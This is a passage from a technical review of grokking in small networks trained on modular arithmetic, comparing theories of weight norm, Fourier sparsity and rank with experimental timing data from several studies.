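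where the hats denote Fourier components. Each frequency contributes a product of three components, but the norm limits the sum of their squares, so concentration pays. With aligned phases, a neuron that divides its power equally among $K$ frequencies contributes only $1/\sqrt{K}$ as much as a neuron with one frequency. That is 0.71 for two frequencies and 0.45 for five. Other weights can also solve the whole task without a sparse spectrum, but their margin is smaller.

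Gromov had already shown that single-frequency neurons are sufficient, by writing down weights that solve the task. In his construction, a neuron with frequency $k$ has input weights $\cos(2\pi k a/p + \varphi_1)$ and $\cos(2\pi k b/p + \varphi_2)$ and output weights $\cos(2\pi k c/p + \varphi_3)$. Squaring the sum of the two input waves produces, among other terms, a wave in $a+b$. Multiplying that wave by the output weights gives

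$$\tfrac12\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k (a+b-c)}{p} + \varphi_1 + \varphi_2 - \varphi_3\right)$$

and some further waves. If $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2 = \varphi_3$, the phases drop out and this term peaks at the right answer in every neuron. The further waves keep random phases, so they mostly cancel when the network has many neurons. Morwani and colleagues' theorem requires the same phase condition, and Gromov's trained networks approximately satisfied it. The construction proves that a periodic solution exists, though not that training will reach it.

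The theorem supports Fourier sparsity only within individual neurons. It applies to networks with at least $4(p-1)$ neurons and to the complete addition table, and it requires all $(p-1)/2$ frequencies to appear in the network. Each neuron's IPR should therefore be as high as possible, while the pooled spectrum should not be sparse and the input matrix should have a high rank. The one-hidden-layer network of Mehendale and Chopra fits this description, since it uses 45 of its 48 frequencies. Their transformers don't fit it, because about four frequencies hold most of the embedding's power.

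The choice of norm may explain part of the difference. Morwani and colleagues add up the cubes of the neurons' norms. A neuron's output also grows with the cube of its norm, so splitting one neuron into several smaller ones with the same combined output leaves this sum unchanged. Ordinary weight decay adds up squares instead, so $K$ equal neurons produce only $1/\sqrt{K}$ of the output of a single neuron with the same sum of squares. Spreading the weights over more frequencies then reduces the output, and helps only if it widens the correct answer's lead over the wrong ones enough to compensate. The theorem does not cover this case. When Morwani and colleagues trained a network with ReLU neurons (which set negative inputs to zero) and an ordinary squared penalty, each neuron had about 90% of its power in one frequency, compared with almost exactly 100% under the theorem's conditions.

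### Norm minimization after memorization

Margin maximization describes where training should end, and *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) proves a result about the path the weights take during training. Its simplest example is a model with two weights, $\hat y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, trained only on $1 + 1 = 2$. Any weights that sum to 2 fit this example. Starting from $(-1, 1)$, training first moves the weights to about $(0, 2)$, which raises their norm from 1.41 to 2. Weight decay then moves them along the line of perfect fits to about $(1, 1)$, where the norm is 1.41 again and the model can add any two numbers.

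In a larger network, the weights with zero training loss form a curved surface instead of a line. Musat proves that, close to this surface, the gradient of the loss points almost straight back at it. The gradient keeps the network near the surface but does not move it along the surface, so weight decay determines the direction of travel. The network moves in whichever direction lowers the norm fastest without raising the loss. The proof has five conditions:

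- The loss is squared error, and the network starts from zero loss.
- The network has at least as many weights as there are output values to fit in the training set.
- Its output is a sufficiently smooth function of its weights.
- Training takes infinitely small steps.
- The weight decay coefficient $\lambda$ approaches zero.

Under these conditions, training with infinitely small steps never increases the total $L(\theta) + \lambda\|\theta\|^2$. The loss $L$ starts at zero and can't become negative, so the norm $\|\theta\|$ can never exceed its initial value.

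Musat also simulated the process for addition modulo 37. He updated the input weights by an approximate formula derived from this theory and, at every step, set the output weights to the smallest that fit the training data exactly, so training loss was zero throughout. Test accuracy stayed at chance for the first 500 steps and was perfect after about 2,000, by which time the numbers lay on circles. Pressure to reduce the weight norm can therefore produce delayed generalization and Fourier structure without further improvement in fit.

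But the theorem does not require the training answers to follow a rule, so the norm should also fall in a network that has memorized random answers. Varma and colleagues' results suggest that, when the dataset is large, memorizing networks should end up at a higher norm than generalizing ones. Using that difference to tell them apart would require knowing what norm to expect for the particular network and dataset.

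The limit of small steps matters in practice. The norm of Mehendale and Chopra's one-hidden-layer network rose late in training, when the gradients were so small that AdamW behaved like ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000. When they continued training from step 20,000 with AdamW's settings changed to lower this effective learning rate to 1,000, the norm of the input matrix fell instead, from 726 to 658. The standard transformer breaks Musat's conditions in other ways, since it is trained on cross-entropy with strong weight decay.

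### How training selects frequencies

None of this explains how gradient descent finds waves in the first place, given that the inputs are arbitrary symbols. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* traces them to the training data. If $a = 3$, every $b$ goes with the answer $b + 3$, so this row of the addition table is the list of numbers shifted by 3 places. Every other row is a shift by a different amount. Shifting a wave only changes its phase, which makes the Fourier waves the natural components of all these shifts at once. When the weights are small, the data affect the gradient mainly through the shifts, and each frequency in each neuron evolves almost independently of the others:

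$$\frac{d\hat u}{dt} \approx C\,\hat w\,\overline{\hat v} - \lambda \hat u,$$

with matching equations for $\hat v$ and $\hat w$. (The bar denotes the complex conjugate, and $C$ is a constant.) If the three components have equal size $r$ and aligned phases, this reduces to

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = C r^2 - \lambda r .$$

Weight decay creates a threshold: a component grows if it starts above $\lambda / C$ and shrinks to zero if it starts below. Small differences in starting size also widen quickly. Without weight decay and with $C = 1$, components that start at 1.0 and 0.8 reach 10 and 2.9 by time 0.9. These equations hold only while the weights are small, so real growth levels off.

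*Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives the equations for the complete table, then shows that training on a random sample adds an error that averages to zero. Its experiments use 80% of the table with a tenth of the training answers replaced at random. As test accuracy rose, most neurons shrank toward zero, and the few that grew had sparse spectra.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* contains a related proof that also assumes small initial weights and neurons that square their inputs, but includes the role of phase. A frequency's growth rate depends on the cosine of its misalignment, the gap between its output phase and twice its input phase. Training gradually closes this gap. The frequency that comes to dominate a neuron starts with a large size and a small misalignment. Each neuron has its own dominant frequency, so a wide network can still end up with every frequency.

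In networks with a trainable embedding, all neurons use the same few waves. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, found that only three to five frequencies survived in such networks, and that more survived when the embedding had more dimensions. The number may be smaller because neurons share the embedding, so a wave adds to the weight norm there only once but can serve many neurons. None of these proofs covers that case, though. When Ding and colleagues kept only one frequency of a trained network, it could not do the task. Keeping two left a high loss, and keeping three brought the loss close to zero.

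The initial weights partly predict which frequencies survive. Ding and colleagues trained 50 networks from each of ten initial embeddings, varying the other weights and the data split. A frequency's initial power in the embedding correlated at 0.85 with the share of runs in which it survived. The effect is causal, since raising one frequency's power far above the others before training made that frequency survive almost every time, and shrinking its power made it survive only rarely.

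Their classifier for individual cases, which used initial power and early growth to separate surviving from dead frequencies, is less convincing. Its accuracy was 83.8%. A modulus of 59 gives 29 frequencies, so if three to five survive, guessing that every frequency dies would be right 83–90% of the time. Unless the two classes were balanced, the classifier did no better than that guess.

Most of these results concern small initial weights and nearly complete data. A grokking network has memorized a partial table and has large weights by the time it generalizes. For that case, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* offers observations instead of a proof, from a network trained on 75% of the table for addition modulo 23:

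1. During memorization, the norm rises quickly. All frequencies in a neuron grow, at different speeds, and together they fit the training data without generalizing.
2. In the first stage of generalization, each neuron's dominant frequency keeps growing while weight decay prunes the others. Test loss drops sharply, but the norm is still rising.
3. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominates, and test accuracy slowly approaches 100%.

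### How long the delay should be

If only weight decay changes the weights after memorization, it multiplies the norm by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The norm then decays exponentially, and the time it takes to fall from its memorizing value to its generalizing value is

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\|\theta_{\text{mem}}\|}{\|\theta_{\text{post}}\|}.$$

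*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) derives a law of this form and tests it on one-layer transformers. The paper writes the law with squared norms, which would double the predicted delay because squared norms shrink twice as fast, but its tabulated predictions match the version above.

For $p = 97$, the average squared norm was 4,297 at memorization and 307 after grokking. The corresponding norms are 65.6 and 17.5, and their ratio of 3.74 has a logarithm of 1.32. With $\eta\lambda = 0.001$, the predicted delay is about 1,320 steps. The observed delay up to 99% test accuracy averaged 950 steps.

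Weight decay alone could have lowered the squared norm only to about 640 in 950 steps, so these networks probably generalized long before their norm had finished falling. The measured contraction supports this, because the squared norm approached its final level at about 0.14% per step, slower than the 0.2% expected from weight decay alone. The gradient of the loss therefore appears to have slowed the contraction. Truong and colleagues conclude that AdamW speeds it up, but they compare the measured rate with 0.1%, which is the rate for the unsquared norm.

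The formula's predicted delays correlated with the observed delays at 0.91 across 49 runs with seven different moduli. But it underestimated how much the delay grew when the modulus $p$ fell from 127 to 53. The average prediction rose from 1,004 to 1,679 steps, while the observed delay rose from 585 to 2,086. The formula also predicts that cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 should make grokking take about ten times as long if the norm ratio stays the same. It took 57 times as long, and one of five runs did not grok.

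The derivation also assumes part of what it sets out to explain, because it takes for granted that test loss stays high while the norm is above its generalizing value. The generalizing norm is known only after a run has grokked. A version of the formula that makes its prediction at the memorization step had an average error of 35% over 60 seeds. The logarithm applies only when the norm is free to shrink. When Truong and colleagues held the norm fixed in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, the delay grew exponentially with the norm.

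### Where the predictions conflict

| Theory | Setting of the proof | Weight norm | Fourier sparsity | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency, Varma and colleagues | Two lookup tables with adjustable strengths | Falls as the general circuit takes over | No prediction | No prediction |
| Margin maximization, Morwani and colleagues | One hidden layer, squared inputs, complete table | No prediction about timing | One frequency per neuron, all frequencies overall | High |
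| Norm minimization, Musat | Squared error, tiny steps, vanishing decay | Falls from memorization onward | Circles form in a simulation | No prediction |
| Frequency competition, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* | Squared inputs, small initial weights | Rises until after test loss has dropped (observed) | Rises within each neuron, starting early | No prediction |
| Norm contraction, Truong and colleagues | Nearly linear network close to zero loss | Falls throughout the delay | Complete when the norm reaches its final value | No prediction |

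The main disagreement is over whether the weight norm rises or falls while the circuit forms. It should fall if the network stays at zero loss and only weight decay changes the weights. It can rise if the loss gradient still enlarges the useful waves faster than weight decay removes the rest. Both processes can occur at once in different neurons, as in the experiments of *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, and the total norm reflects only their net effect.

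The strength of weight decay per step may affect that balance. In the run with three phases, the learning rate was 0.0001 and the decay coefficient was 2, so decay alone would take about 3,500 steps to halve a weight, compared with about 700 in the standard transformer. In the slower run, the norm fell after the sharp drop in test loss, so it would have given no warning of that drop. In Gromov's network, which had no weight decay, the norms started growing when grokking began.

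Of the three properties, low rank has the least theoretical support. It would follow if the embedding kept only a few frequencies, but the theorem about margins predicts the opposite for networks with one hidden layer. A more general argument for low rank applies to two matrices that multiply each other directly, such as the unembedding and the MLP's output matrix. A direction of strength $\sigma$ in their product needs strengths $s$ and $t$ in the two matrices with $st = \sigma$, and the minimum of $\tfrac12(s^2 + t^2)$ is then $\sigma$. Weight decay on the two matrices therefore acts like a penalty on the sum of the product's singular values. Four directions of strength 1 give the same Frobenius norm as one direction of strength 2, but their penalty is twice as large.

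This favours low rank in both memorizing and generalizing networks, and it does not apply to two matrices with a nonlinearity between them. In a continued run of Mehendale and Chopra's one-hidden-layer network, the input matrix's norm fell from 726 to 658 while its effective rank rose slightly, from 115.1 to 117.8. If rank falls mainly because weight decay removes memorizing directions, it should also fall late. In their transformers, the steepest drop in rank came about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%.

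## The first case study: one transformer followed through training

The theories disagree about whether the weight norm rises or falls while the generalizing circuit forms. The norm fell in Nanda and colleagues' main network, starting about 8,000 steps before test loss fell. They had already worked out which weights do the addition, so they could compare the norm and the Fourier sparsity with the growth of the circuit. They did not track rank during training, but the finished network has a clear low-rank structure.

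### The finished network

Besides the five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), the embedding $W_E$ has a strong wave at frequency 31, which the later layers do not use. Two of the four attention heads multiply the waves for $a$ by the waves for $b$, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two heads together amplify the waves at all five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these two heads compensate for it. If so, the size of a wave in $W_E$ understates its size in the computation.

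Most hidden neurons work at one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a formula containing only waves of a single key frequency and products of two such waves explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Of these neurons, 44 work at frequency 14.

The neuron-logit map $W_L$ could have rank up to 113, but almost all of it lies in ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. Each direction corresponds to one combination of neuron activations. If the network adds by rotation, that combination should be proportional to $\cos(w(a+b))$ or $\sin(w(a+b))$. The expected wave explains 93–98% of the combination's variance.

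Nanda and colleagues also altered the network's internal values and measured the loss:

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their single-frequency formulas | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the waves in $a+b$ in those formulas | $5.5 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the answer scores | $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
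| Keep only the ten directions that $W_L$ reads from the neurons | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

A uniform guess over the 113 answers has a loss of $\ln 113 = 4.73$, so the network does worse than guessing without the ten directions. With only those directions it does better than the intact network, presumably because the rest is mostly noise left over from memorization. The four networks with other seeds behaved the same way. Removing their key frequencies raised the loss from about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to between 6.5 and 11, while removing all other frequencies lowered it to about $6 \times 10^{-8}$.

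This is strong evidence about which components the finished network depends on, but it does not establish when those components formed or whether their growth determined when grokking occurred.

### The three phases

Nanda and colleagues applied the same removals to checkpoints from earlier in training and divided the run into three phases:

| Measure | Memorization (steps 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
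|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | Stays high | Stays high | Falls suddenly |
| Restricted loss | Stays high | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls with training loss | Rises | Levels off |
| Gini coefficients of $W_E$ and $W_L$ | Almost flat | Rise slowly | Rise sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | Rises | Falls smoothly | Falls sharply |

The memorization phase ends much later than the memorization step, which is defined by accuracy. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, an independent rerun of the recipe, training accuracy passed 99% at step 136. Training loss takes longer to settle. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, plotted a run with the same setup in which training loss took just over 1,000 steps to fall below 10⁻⁶.

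Excluded loss falls along with training loss during memorization, so removing the five key frequencies at this stage does little harm to the network's answers on the training data. This fits the measure's assumption that memorization spreads over the whole spectrum. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), Nanda conceded that this assumption isn't obvious, since a memorizing network might use the same frequencies.

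In the second phase, training loss barely changes but excluded loss climbs. The network still answers the training pairs correctly, but more of those answers depend on the key frequencies. Restricted loss starts falling, so the waves alone are getting better at the task. In an earlier write-up, Nanda and Lieberum kept only the key waves in $a+b$ and computed the loss separately on training and test pairs. The two curves were almost identical. If those waves had contained memorized answers, the loss should have been lower on the training pairs.

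Test loss stays high all this time because the memorizing weights produce large, arbitrary scores for pairs the network has never seen. The circuit favours the right answer, but those scores outweigh it. During cleanup, weight decay removes the memorizing weights and test loss drops. Nanda attributes the suddenness to a feedback loop, though he called this a guess in the interview with Filan. As the circuit improves, the memorizing weights contribute less to lowering the training loss, so the gradient that maintains them weakens. Once weight decay is stronger than that gradient, the weights shrink and contribute even less, which weakens the gradient further.

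The last two phases, circuit formation and cleanup, are not sharply separated. Nanda and colleagues write that the circuit forms "well before" grokking. But Nanda and Lieberum, describing the same run, saw the isolated circuit's loss fall abruptly between steps 8,000 and 12,000, and dated the removal of memorization to between steps 9,000 and 13,000. Restricted loss also keeps falling throughout cleanup. The drop in test loss therefore probably comes partly from a stronger circuit and partly from the removal of the memorizing weights. The run does rule out the possibility that the network found the solution only at the last moment, since excluded loss had been rising for thousands of steps.

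### What the early measures require

Restricted and excluded loss change early and track the circuit, but computing them requires data and the key frequencies of the finished network. Nanda told Filan that having to understand the final circuit first was a major weakness of the approach.

Nanda and colleagues offer a partial solution, which is to remove each of the 56 frequencies in turn, rather than the five known ones together, and take the largest excluded loss. The resulting curves were broadly similar. This calculation doesn't require knowing how the run ends, but it still requires knowing that the network works with waves.

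Excluded loss is a loss on the training pairs, but finding the waves in the answer scores requires running the network on all 12,769 pairs and treating the scores as one large grid. Nanda and Lieberum acknowledge that their version therefore technically depends on the test data too, and they suggest that fitting the waves to the training pairs alone would probably suffice.

### Why the Gini coefficient rises late

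Fourier sparsity does not have these data requirements, but it rises sharply only as test loss falls. In the main run and all four runs with other seeds, the Gini coefficients of $W_E$ and $W_L$ rose slowly during memorization and circuit formation, then quickly during cleanup. The slow rise would be hard to use as a warning because it begins during memorization, when excluded loss shows no sign of a general circuit, and Nanda and colleagues identify no change in the slope of the Gini curves that would mark the start of circuit formation.

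The formula accounts for some of the delay. Suppose all 56 frequencies start with norm 1, and five of them then grow to norm 3 while the others don't change. The Gini coefficient on norms, which Nanda and colleagues used, rises from 0 to only 0.14, because the 51 small frequencies still make up most of the total. If those 51 then shrink to 0.1 while the five stay at 3, it rises to 0.66. So most of the increase comes from the other 51 shrinking, which is what happens in cleanup. A Gini coefficient on powers would respond sooner, reaching 0.38 after the first change and 0.90 after the second.

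A plot of the whole spectrum can show more than the single score. Nanda and Lieberum plot the embedding at step 7,000, about 2,000 steps before test loss began to fall, and say it has "clearly begun to be sparse". In a similar run by 575-lab, the four final frequencies held 12% of the embedding's power at step 1,000, 54% at the grokking onset (90% test accuracy, step 10,017) and 92% at the end. Four frequencies of average power would hold 7%. About half of the rise after step 1,000 had therefore occurred by the onset.

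The four frequencies also developed at different times. 575-lab measured how cleanly the embedding arranged the numbers in a circle at each frequency. Frequency 34 passed 90% on this measure at step 4,100, almost 6,000 steps before the onset, while the other three passed it between steps 8,400 and 10,300. That is a long lead for a measure computed only from weights, but it comes from one run in a personal code repository, and 575-lab chose the four frequencies with hindsight. The page doesn't show this measure for the frequencies that died out, so some of them may also have formed clean circles.

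### Why the norm falls early

The sum of squared weights gives the earliest weight-only signal in the main run. It rises steeply while the network memorizes, peaks at about the time training loss levels off, and then falls smoothly throughout circuit formation. Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay probably drives circuit formation. The fall is consistent with that inference and with theories in which the network drifts toward smaller weights at nearly constant training loss.

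Some of the early fall has a simpler cause, however. Between steps 1,000 and 3,000, the two MLP matrices shrank until their norms matched those of the other matrices. Nanda and Lieberum explain this by noting that if one matrix feeds into another, multiplying the first by a number and dividing the second by it leaves the output the same. For example, two matrices with norms 4 and 1 have a sum of squares of 17. Rescaled to norms of 2 and 2, they produce the same output with a sum of 8. Weight decay pushes toward this balance whether the matrices hold a general rule or memorized answers, so a drop in the total norm at this stage need not come from the new circuit.

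The turning point is also a poor guide to when grokking will happen. All five runs finished memorizing by about step 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. Nanda and colleagues plot the sum of squared weights only for the main network. If the sum also turns down at the end of memorization in the other runs, it does so at about the same step in runs that grok at different times. The second, sharper fall follows the transition more closely, but it coincides with the drop in test loss and so gives little warning.

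### The frequency that nothing uses

Frequency 31 is a problem for any measure based on the embedding alone. It is one of the six strong waves in $W_E$, yet no cluster of neurons uses it and $W_L$ has no appreciable component at that frequency. Nanda and Lieberum could not explain why the network keeps it. They noticed frequencies 25 and 31 competing between steps 12,000 and 14,000, so frequency 31 may be left over from an unfinished circuit, but they did not trace its origin.

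The Gini coefficient can't show this. It would be 0.89 for six equally strong frequencies out of 56 and 0.91 for five, whether or not the later layers used them. Comparing $W_E$ with $W_L$ is more informative and still needs no data. A frequency that is strong in both is available at the input and can affect the output, whereas frequency 31 appears only in $W_E$.

Some frequencies also grow and then fade during training. In the rerun by 575-lab, frequency 6 grew to 2.8% of the embedding's power by step 9,000, then fell to 0.1% by step 15,000. Frequency 25 reached 7% at step 12,000, after the network had generalized, and then nearly vanished. An earlier run with the same code settings, seed and data split ended with five frequencies instead of four, and the fifth was frequency 6. 575-lab attributes this to tiny rounding differences on the graphics processor. A frequency that is growing in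 the embedding may therefore end up in the final circuit or disappear, and the outcome can differ between runs with the same setup.

### Specificity, cause and prediction

A run that groks can't show whether a measure would also have moved in a run that doesn't. Nanda and colleagues offer one such comparison, a network trained without weight decay, which never generalized. Its excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that no general circuit was forming. This supports excluded loss as a specific signal, although they show only one seed. They report no such comparison for the Gini coefficient. This control would not be fair for the norm anyway, because switching off weight decay removes the force that shrinks the weights.

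The evidence on cause is also incomplete. Weight decay affects the timing. With a decay coefficient of 0.01 instead of 1, Nanda and Lieberum's network still grokked but took 60 times as long. But weight decay acts on every matrix, so changing it alters the norm, the balance between matrices and the removal of memorizing weights all at once. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a smaller norm from the effect of a sparser embedding.

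The case study also does not supply a threshold. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks with a modulus of 109, all of which exceeded 99.95% test accuracy. The final Gini coefficient of $W_E$ ranged from 0.68 to 0.78, and two of the five networks ended below 0.70. The values for $W_L$ were closer together, from 0.82 to 0.86, so $W_L$ is the better candidate for a threshold. But with a modulus of 53, networks that generalized ended with $W_L$ values between 0.68 and 0.80, all below the lowest value for 109.

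Nanda and colleagues say they lack a "general notion of criticality" that would let them predict when the transition will happen. Nanda described one rough attempt to Filan, warning that he might be misremembering the details. He collected the network's answer scores at every checkpoint, found the two main directions in which they changed over training, and extrapolated the path. From step 8,000, the method predicted that grokking would happen at step 11,000, and it happened at 10,500. But he had computed the two directions from the whole run, including the part he was trying to predict. When he used only the checkpoints up to step 8,000, the method did not work.

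## Timing across many training runs: what moves before test accuracy

In Nanda and colleagues' main network, the norm started falling about 8,000 steps before the test loss did. This lead time comes from a single network, and networks with the same setup can grok at step 6,500 or at step 21,000. A signal that always appeared at step 1,000 would precede grokking by thousands of steps in every run but would not help predict when grokking will start. With many runs, researchers can check whether a signal's timing varies with the onset of grokking or with some other event, such as memorization.

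### Rank in transformers

Mehendale and Chopra ran this check on the 29 transformers that grokked, saving each network every 250 steps. They mostly tracked the effective rank of the MLP's input matrix, which feeds the 512 hidden neurons. All 29 networks had memorized their training data by step 250. If memorization triggered the fall in rank, the rank would fall at about the same step in every network.

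The effective rank falls twice during training. Weight decay causes the first fall by shrinking the random initial weights to 2% of their size by step 4,000. These weights spread over all directions, so as they vanish, the effective rank drops to about 60% of its starting value and levels off. This happens whether or not the network is about to grok, but someone watching a single run could easily mistake it for a sign that the network is starting to learn a simpler solution.

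The second fall follows the onset closely. Its steepest point comes an average of 905 steps after test accuracy reaches 95%, and it comes after the onset in 27 of the 29 networks. Across networks, the two times have a correlation of 0.99 and a slope of 1.02, so a network that groks 10,000 steps later than another also compresses about 10,000 steps later. Mehendale and Chopra chose this measure using 14 of the networks, where the average lag was 964 steps, and then trained 15 new ones, where it was 850. The similar lags make it unlikely that they tuned the measure to fit the result.

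The second fall in rank begins 1,888 steps before the onset on average, but test accuracy already averages 34% by then. In 28 of the 29 networks, test accuracy passed 10% before this fall began, typically 1,750 steps before. Three networks reached 10% at step 500 through a brief fluctuation, so the comparison means little for them. Anyone with a test set would therefore see test accuracy improve before the rank starts its second fall.

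A fall in rank that begins when test accuracy is 34% could still be a useful signal to someone without a test set. But Mehendale and Chopra can identify the start of the fall only in hindsight, because they define it as the point where the rate of fall reaches a fifth of its maximum, and the maximum comes about 2,800 steps later.

The unembedding shows the transition more clearly than the embedding. At step 12,500, 20 of the 29 networks had grokked. Mehendale and Chopra counted how many singular directions hold 99% of each matrix's sum of squares. For the unembedding, the average was 60 in networks that had not yet grokked and 30 in those that had. The gap was similar for the MLP's input matrix (72 and 32) but much smaller for the embedding (44 and 36).

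*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) reports instead that, in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, the drop in test loss "coincides precisely with the onset of low-rank behavior" in the weight matrices. The claim first appeared in a 2024 paper by Yunis and colleagues, and the main plot supporting it shows one seed.

The two accounts are compatible. In Mehendale and Chopra's networks, the second fall begins while test accuracy is climbing, when test loss should also be dropping. A plot of a whole training run is probably too coarse to separate events 1,000 or 2,000 steps apart. Yunis also plots the entropy of the singular values rather than its exponential, the effective rank. Halving the effective rank lowers the entropy by only 0.69, from around 4, so a gradual early fall would be hard to see.

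### Rank in networks without attention

In Mehendale and Chopra's one-hidden-layer network, effective rank starts to fall well after the onset. They date the start of the fall as the first step at which effective rank is 1% below its highest value so far. The onset came at about step 12,600. On average, the fall started 6,367 steps after the onset and was steepest 9,667 steps after it. The fall started after the onset in all 45 runs, 15 each on addition modulo 97, addition modulo 113 and multiplication modulo 97.

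This is strong evidence that falling rank is not an early sign of grokking in this network, but the late fall may have little to do with grokking. When Mehendale and Chopra varied the weight decay coefficient from 0 to 0.1, the onset moved only from step 12,700 to step 13,400, while the later fall in effective rank shrank from 14.9% to 0.5%. The fall comes from the strongest directions growing after the network has generalized, and weight decay restrains that growth.

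Truong measured the embedding itself, in a network with an embedding and two further layers, trained on addition and multiplication modulo 59. Each setting had six seeds, and each run lasted 200,000 steps with the total norm held fixed. Settling was defined as the first step after the onset (90% test accuracy) at which the squared effective rank had completed 90% of its remaining fall. It came a median of 18,000 steps after the onset for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks had taken to grok. In the fastest-grokking addition runs, the rank was about 50 at the onset and about 7 at the end.

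This lag can never be negative, because Truong looks for settling only after the onset. Only its size is informative, and that depends on how strictly settling is defined. For addition, the lag is 11,500 steps if settling means 80% of the remaining fall, and 24,750 steps if it means 95%. Truong presents the long lag as a correction to Yunis and colleagues, but they dated the start of the fall, whereas Truong dated its end.

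Studies disagree on whether the embedding compresses. Truong cites AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), who found that the embedding's rank stayed largely stable while the ranks of the first layer and of the product of the two matrices fell. Truong does not resolve the disagreement because the two setups differ too much to compare.

Weak weight decay may be part of the explanation. AlQuabeh and colleagues used coefficients between 0.001 and 0.005. At a learning rate of 0.001, even a coefficient of 0.005 would take about 139,000 steps to halve a weight, so random initial weights could keep the embedding's rank high throughout training.

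A late change in the singular values also appears outside arithmetic. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracks the query matrix of the attention heads on two tasks, Dyck (bracket sequences) and SCAN (turning commands into actions). The gap between the matrix's two largest singular values was still small at the grokking step and kept growing long afterwards. On Dyck, the gap grew from 0.03 at the start of training to as much as 1.89 at the end.

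### LayerNorm and the timing of rank

Truong also compared three networks under ordinary weight decay: the one with an embedding and two further layers, a plain transformer, and the same transformer with LayerNorm added. For each, Truong calculated the share of the embedding's total fall in rank that was complete by the onset:

$$\text{share} = \frac{r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{onset}}}{r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{end}}}.$$

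The share of the fall in effective rank that came before the onset was 0.87 in the plain transformer, 0.66 in the network without attention and 0.25 in the transformer with LayerNorm. For example, if an embedding's effective rank starts at 48, is 15 at the onset and ends at 10, the share is 33/38, or 0.87. If it starts at 48, is 39 at the onset and ends at 12, the share is 9/36, or 0.25, and three quarters of the fall comes after the network has generalized.

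Truong's share of 0.87 is calculated from the random initial weights, so it includes the fall that weight decay causes in any network. Truong does not separate this fall from the rest of the compression, so the 0.87 is weak evidence of when the circuit forms or whether the embedding compresses early enough to serve as a warning. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, a similar share of the embedding's fall, 78%, comes before the onset when the initial decay is included. For the MLP's input matrix, the share is 69% with the initial decay and only 37% without it.

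The share also depends on when training stops. In some of Truong's runs without attention and with the weakest weight decay, the network grokked with an embedding rank of about 22 and stayed on a plateau. Much later, the total norm roughly doubled and the rank fell to about 4. If training had stopped on the plateau, those runs would have shown almost no lag.

LayerNorm has a large effect in a comparison that changes nothing else, though the comparison used few seeds. The cause is unclear. Truong first guessed that LayerNorm makes the network insensitive to the size of the embedding vectors, so it can predict correctly before the embedding has simplified. To test this, Truong rescaled each embedding vector to a standard size without adding the rest of LayerNorm, and decided in advance that only a share below 0.40 would support the idea. The share was 0.90, about the same as in the plain transformer.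 Truong has not yet separately tested the other parts of LayerNorm, such as subtracting the mean or normalizing before every block.

The lag can be long even when the share is high. In another set of plain transformers, again with the norm held fixed, the embedding took a median of 27,000 steps after the onset to settle, or about 0.63 times the time to grok. This estimate is uncertain because several of the settings had only one usable seed. At the onset, the effective rank was typically 1.34 times its final value for the embedding and 1.48 times for the unembedding.

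### The margin problem

Effective rank can fall without the network relying on fewer directions. Counting the directions needed to preserve 99% of test accuracy is a more direct test, but that count also depends on how confident the predictions are.

Suppose deleting a direction cuts the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer by 0.2. If the lead was 0.1, the prediction changes, and the direction counts as necessary. If the lead later grows to 0.5, deleting the direction still cuts it by 0.2 but no longer changes the prediction, so the direction no longer counts as necessary.

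This is why the accuracy-based count fell between steps 12,500 and 20,000 in Mehendale and Chopra's one-hidden-layer network, as the median lead grew from 0.105 to 0.470. The count then rose from 65 directions back to 89 by step 100,000, although test accuracy stayed at 100%. The count is a poor measure of the solution's complexity because it can change while the network's answers stay the same.

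The output-based count, the number of directions needed to keep the outputs within 10% of their original values, avoids this problem. It did not fall over the same steps, and it ended at 127, compared with 116 for an untrained network and 123 for one trained on random answers. By this standard, the network never came to need fewer directions.

The loss function explains much of this. Mehendale and Chopra trained the network with squared error to output 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. That target contains all the Fourier components in equal amounts, so leaving out even one frequency changes the outputs by $\sqrt{2/97}$, or about 14%, which exceeds the 10% limit. Cross-entropy only requires the right answer to have the highest score. When they trained the same network with cross-entropy, the count fell to 70 or 81, depending on the learning rate, but only after the onset. It was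 still about 120 when the network grokked.

In the transformers, the narrowing is real and accompanies the rise in test accuracy. Three thousand steps before the onset, when test accuracy averaged 16%, the embedding, the unembedding and the two MLP matrices each needed between 27 and 53 directions to preserve the outputs. At the onset they needed 11–17, and 3,000 steps later 9–14. Mehendale and Chopra dated the halfway point of each change:

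| Quantity | Halfway point, in steps before the onset |
|---|---|
| Restricted loss | 1,966 |
| Excluded loss | 1,026 |
| Output-based count, MLP output matrix | 957 |
| Output-based count, MLP input matrix | 862 |
| Output-based count, unembedding | 741 |
| Output-based count, embedding | −26 |

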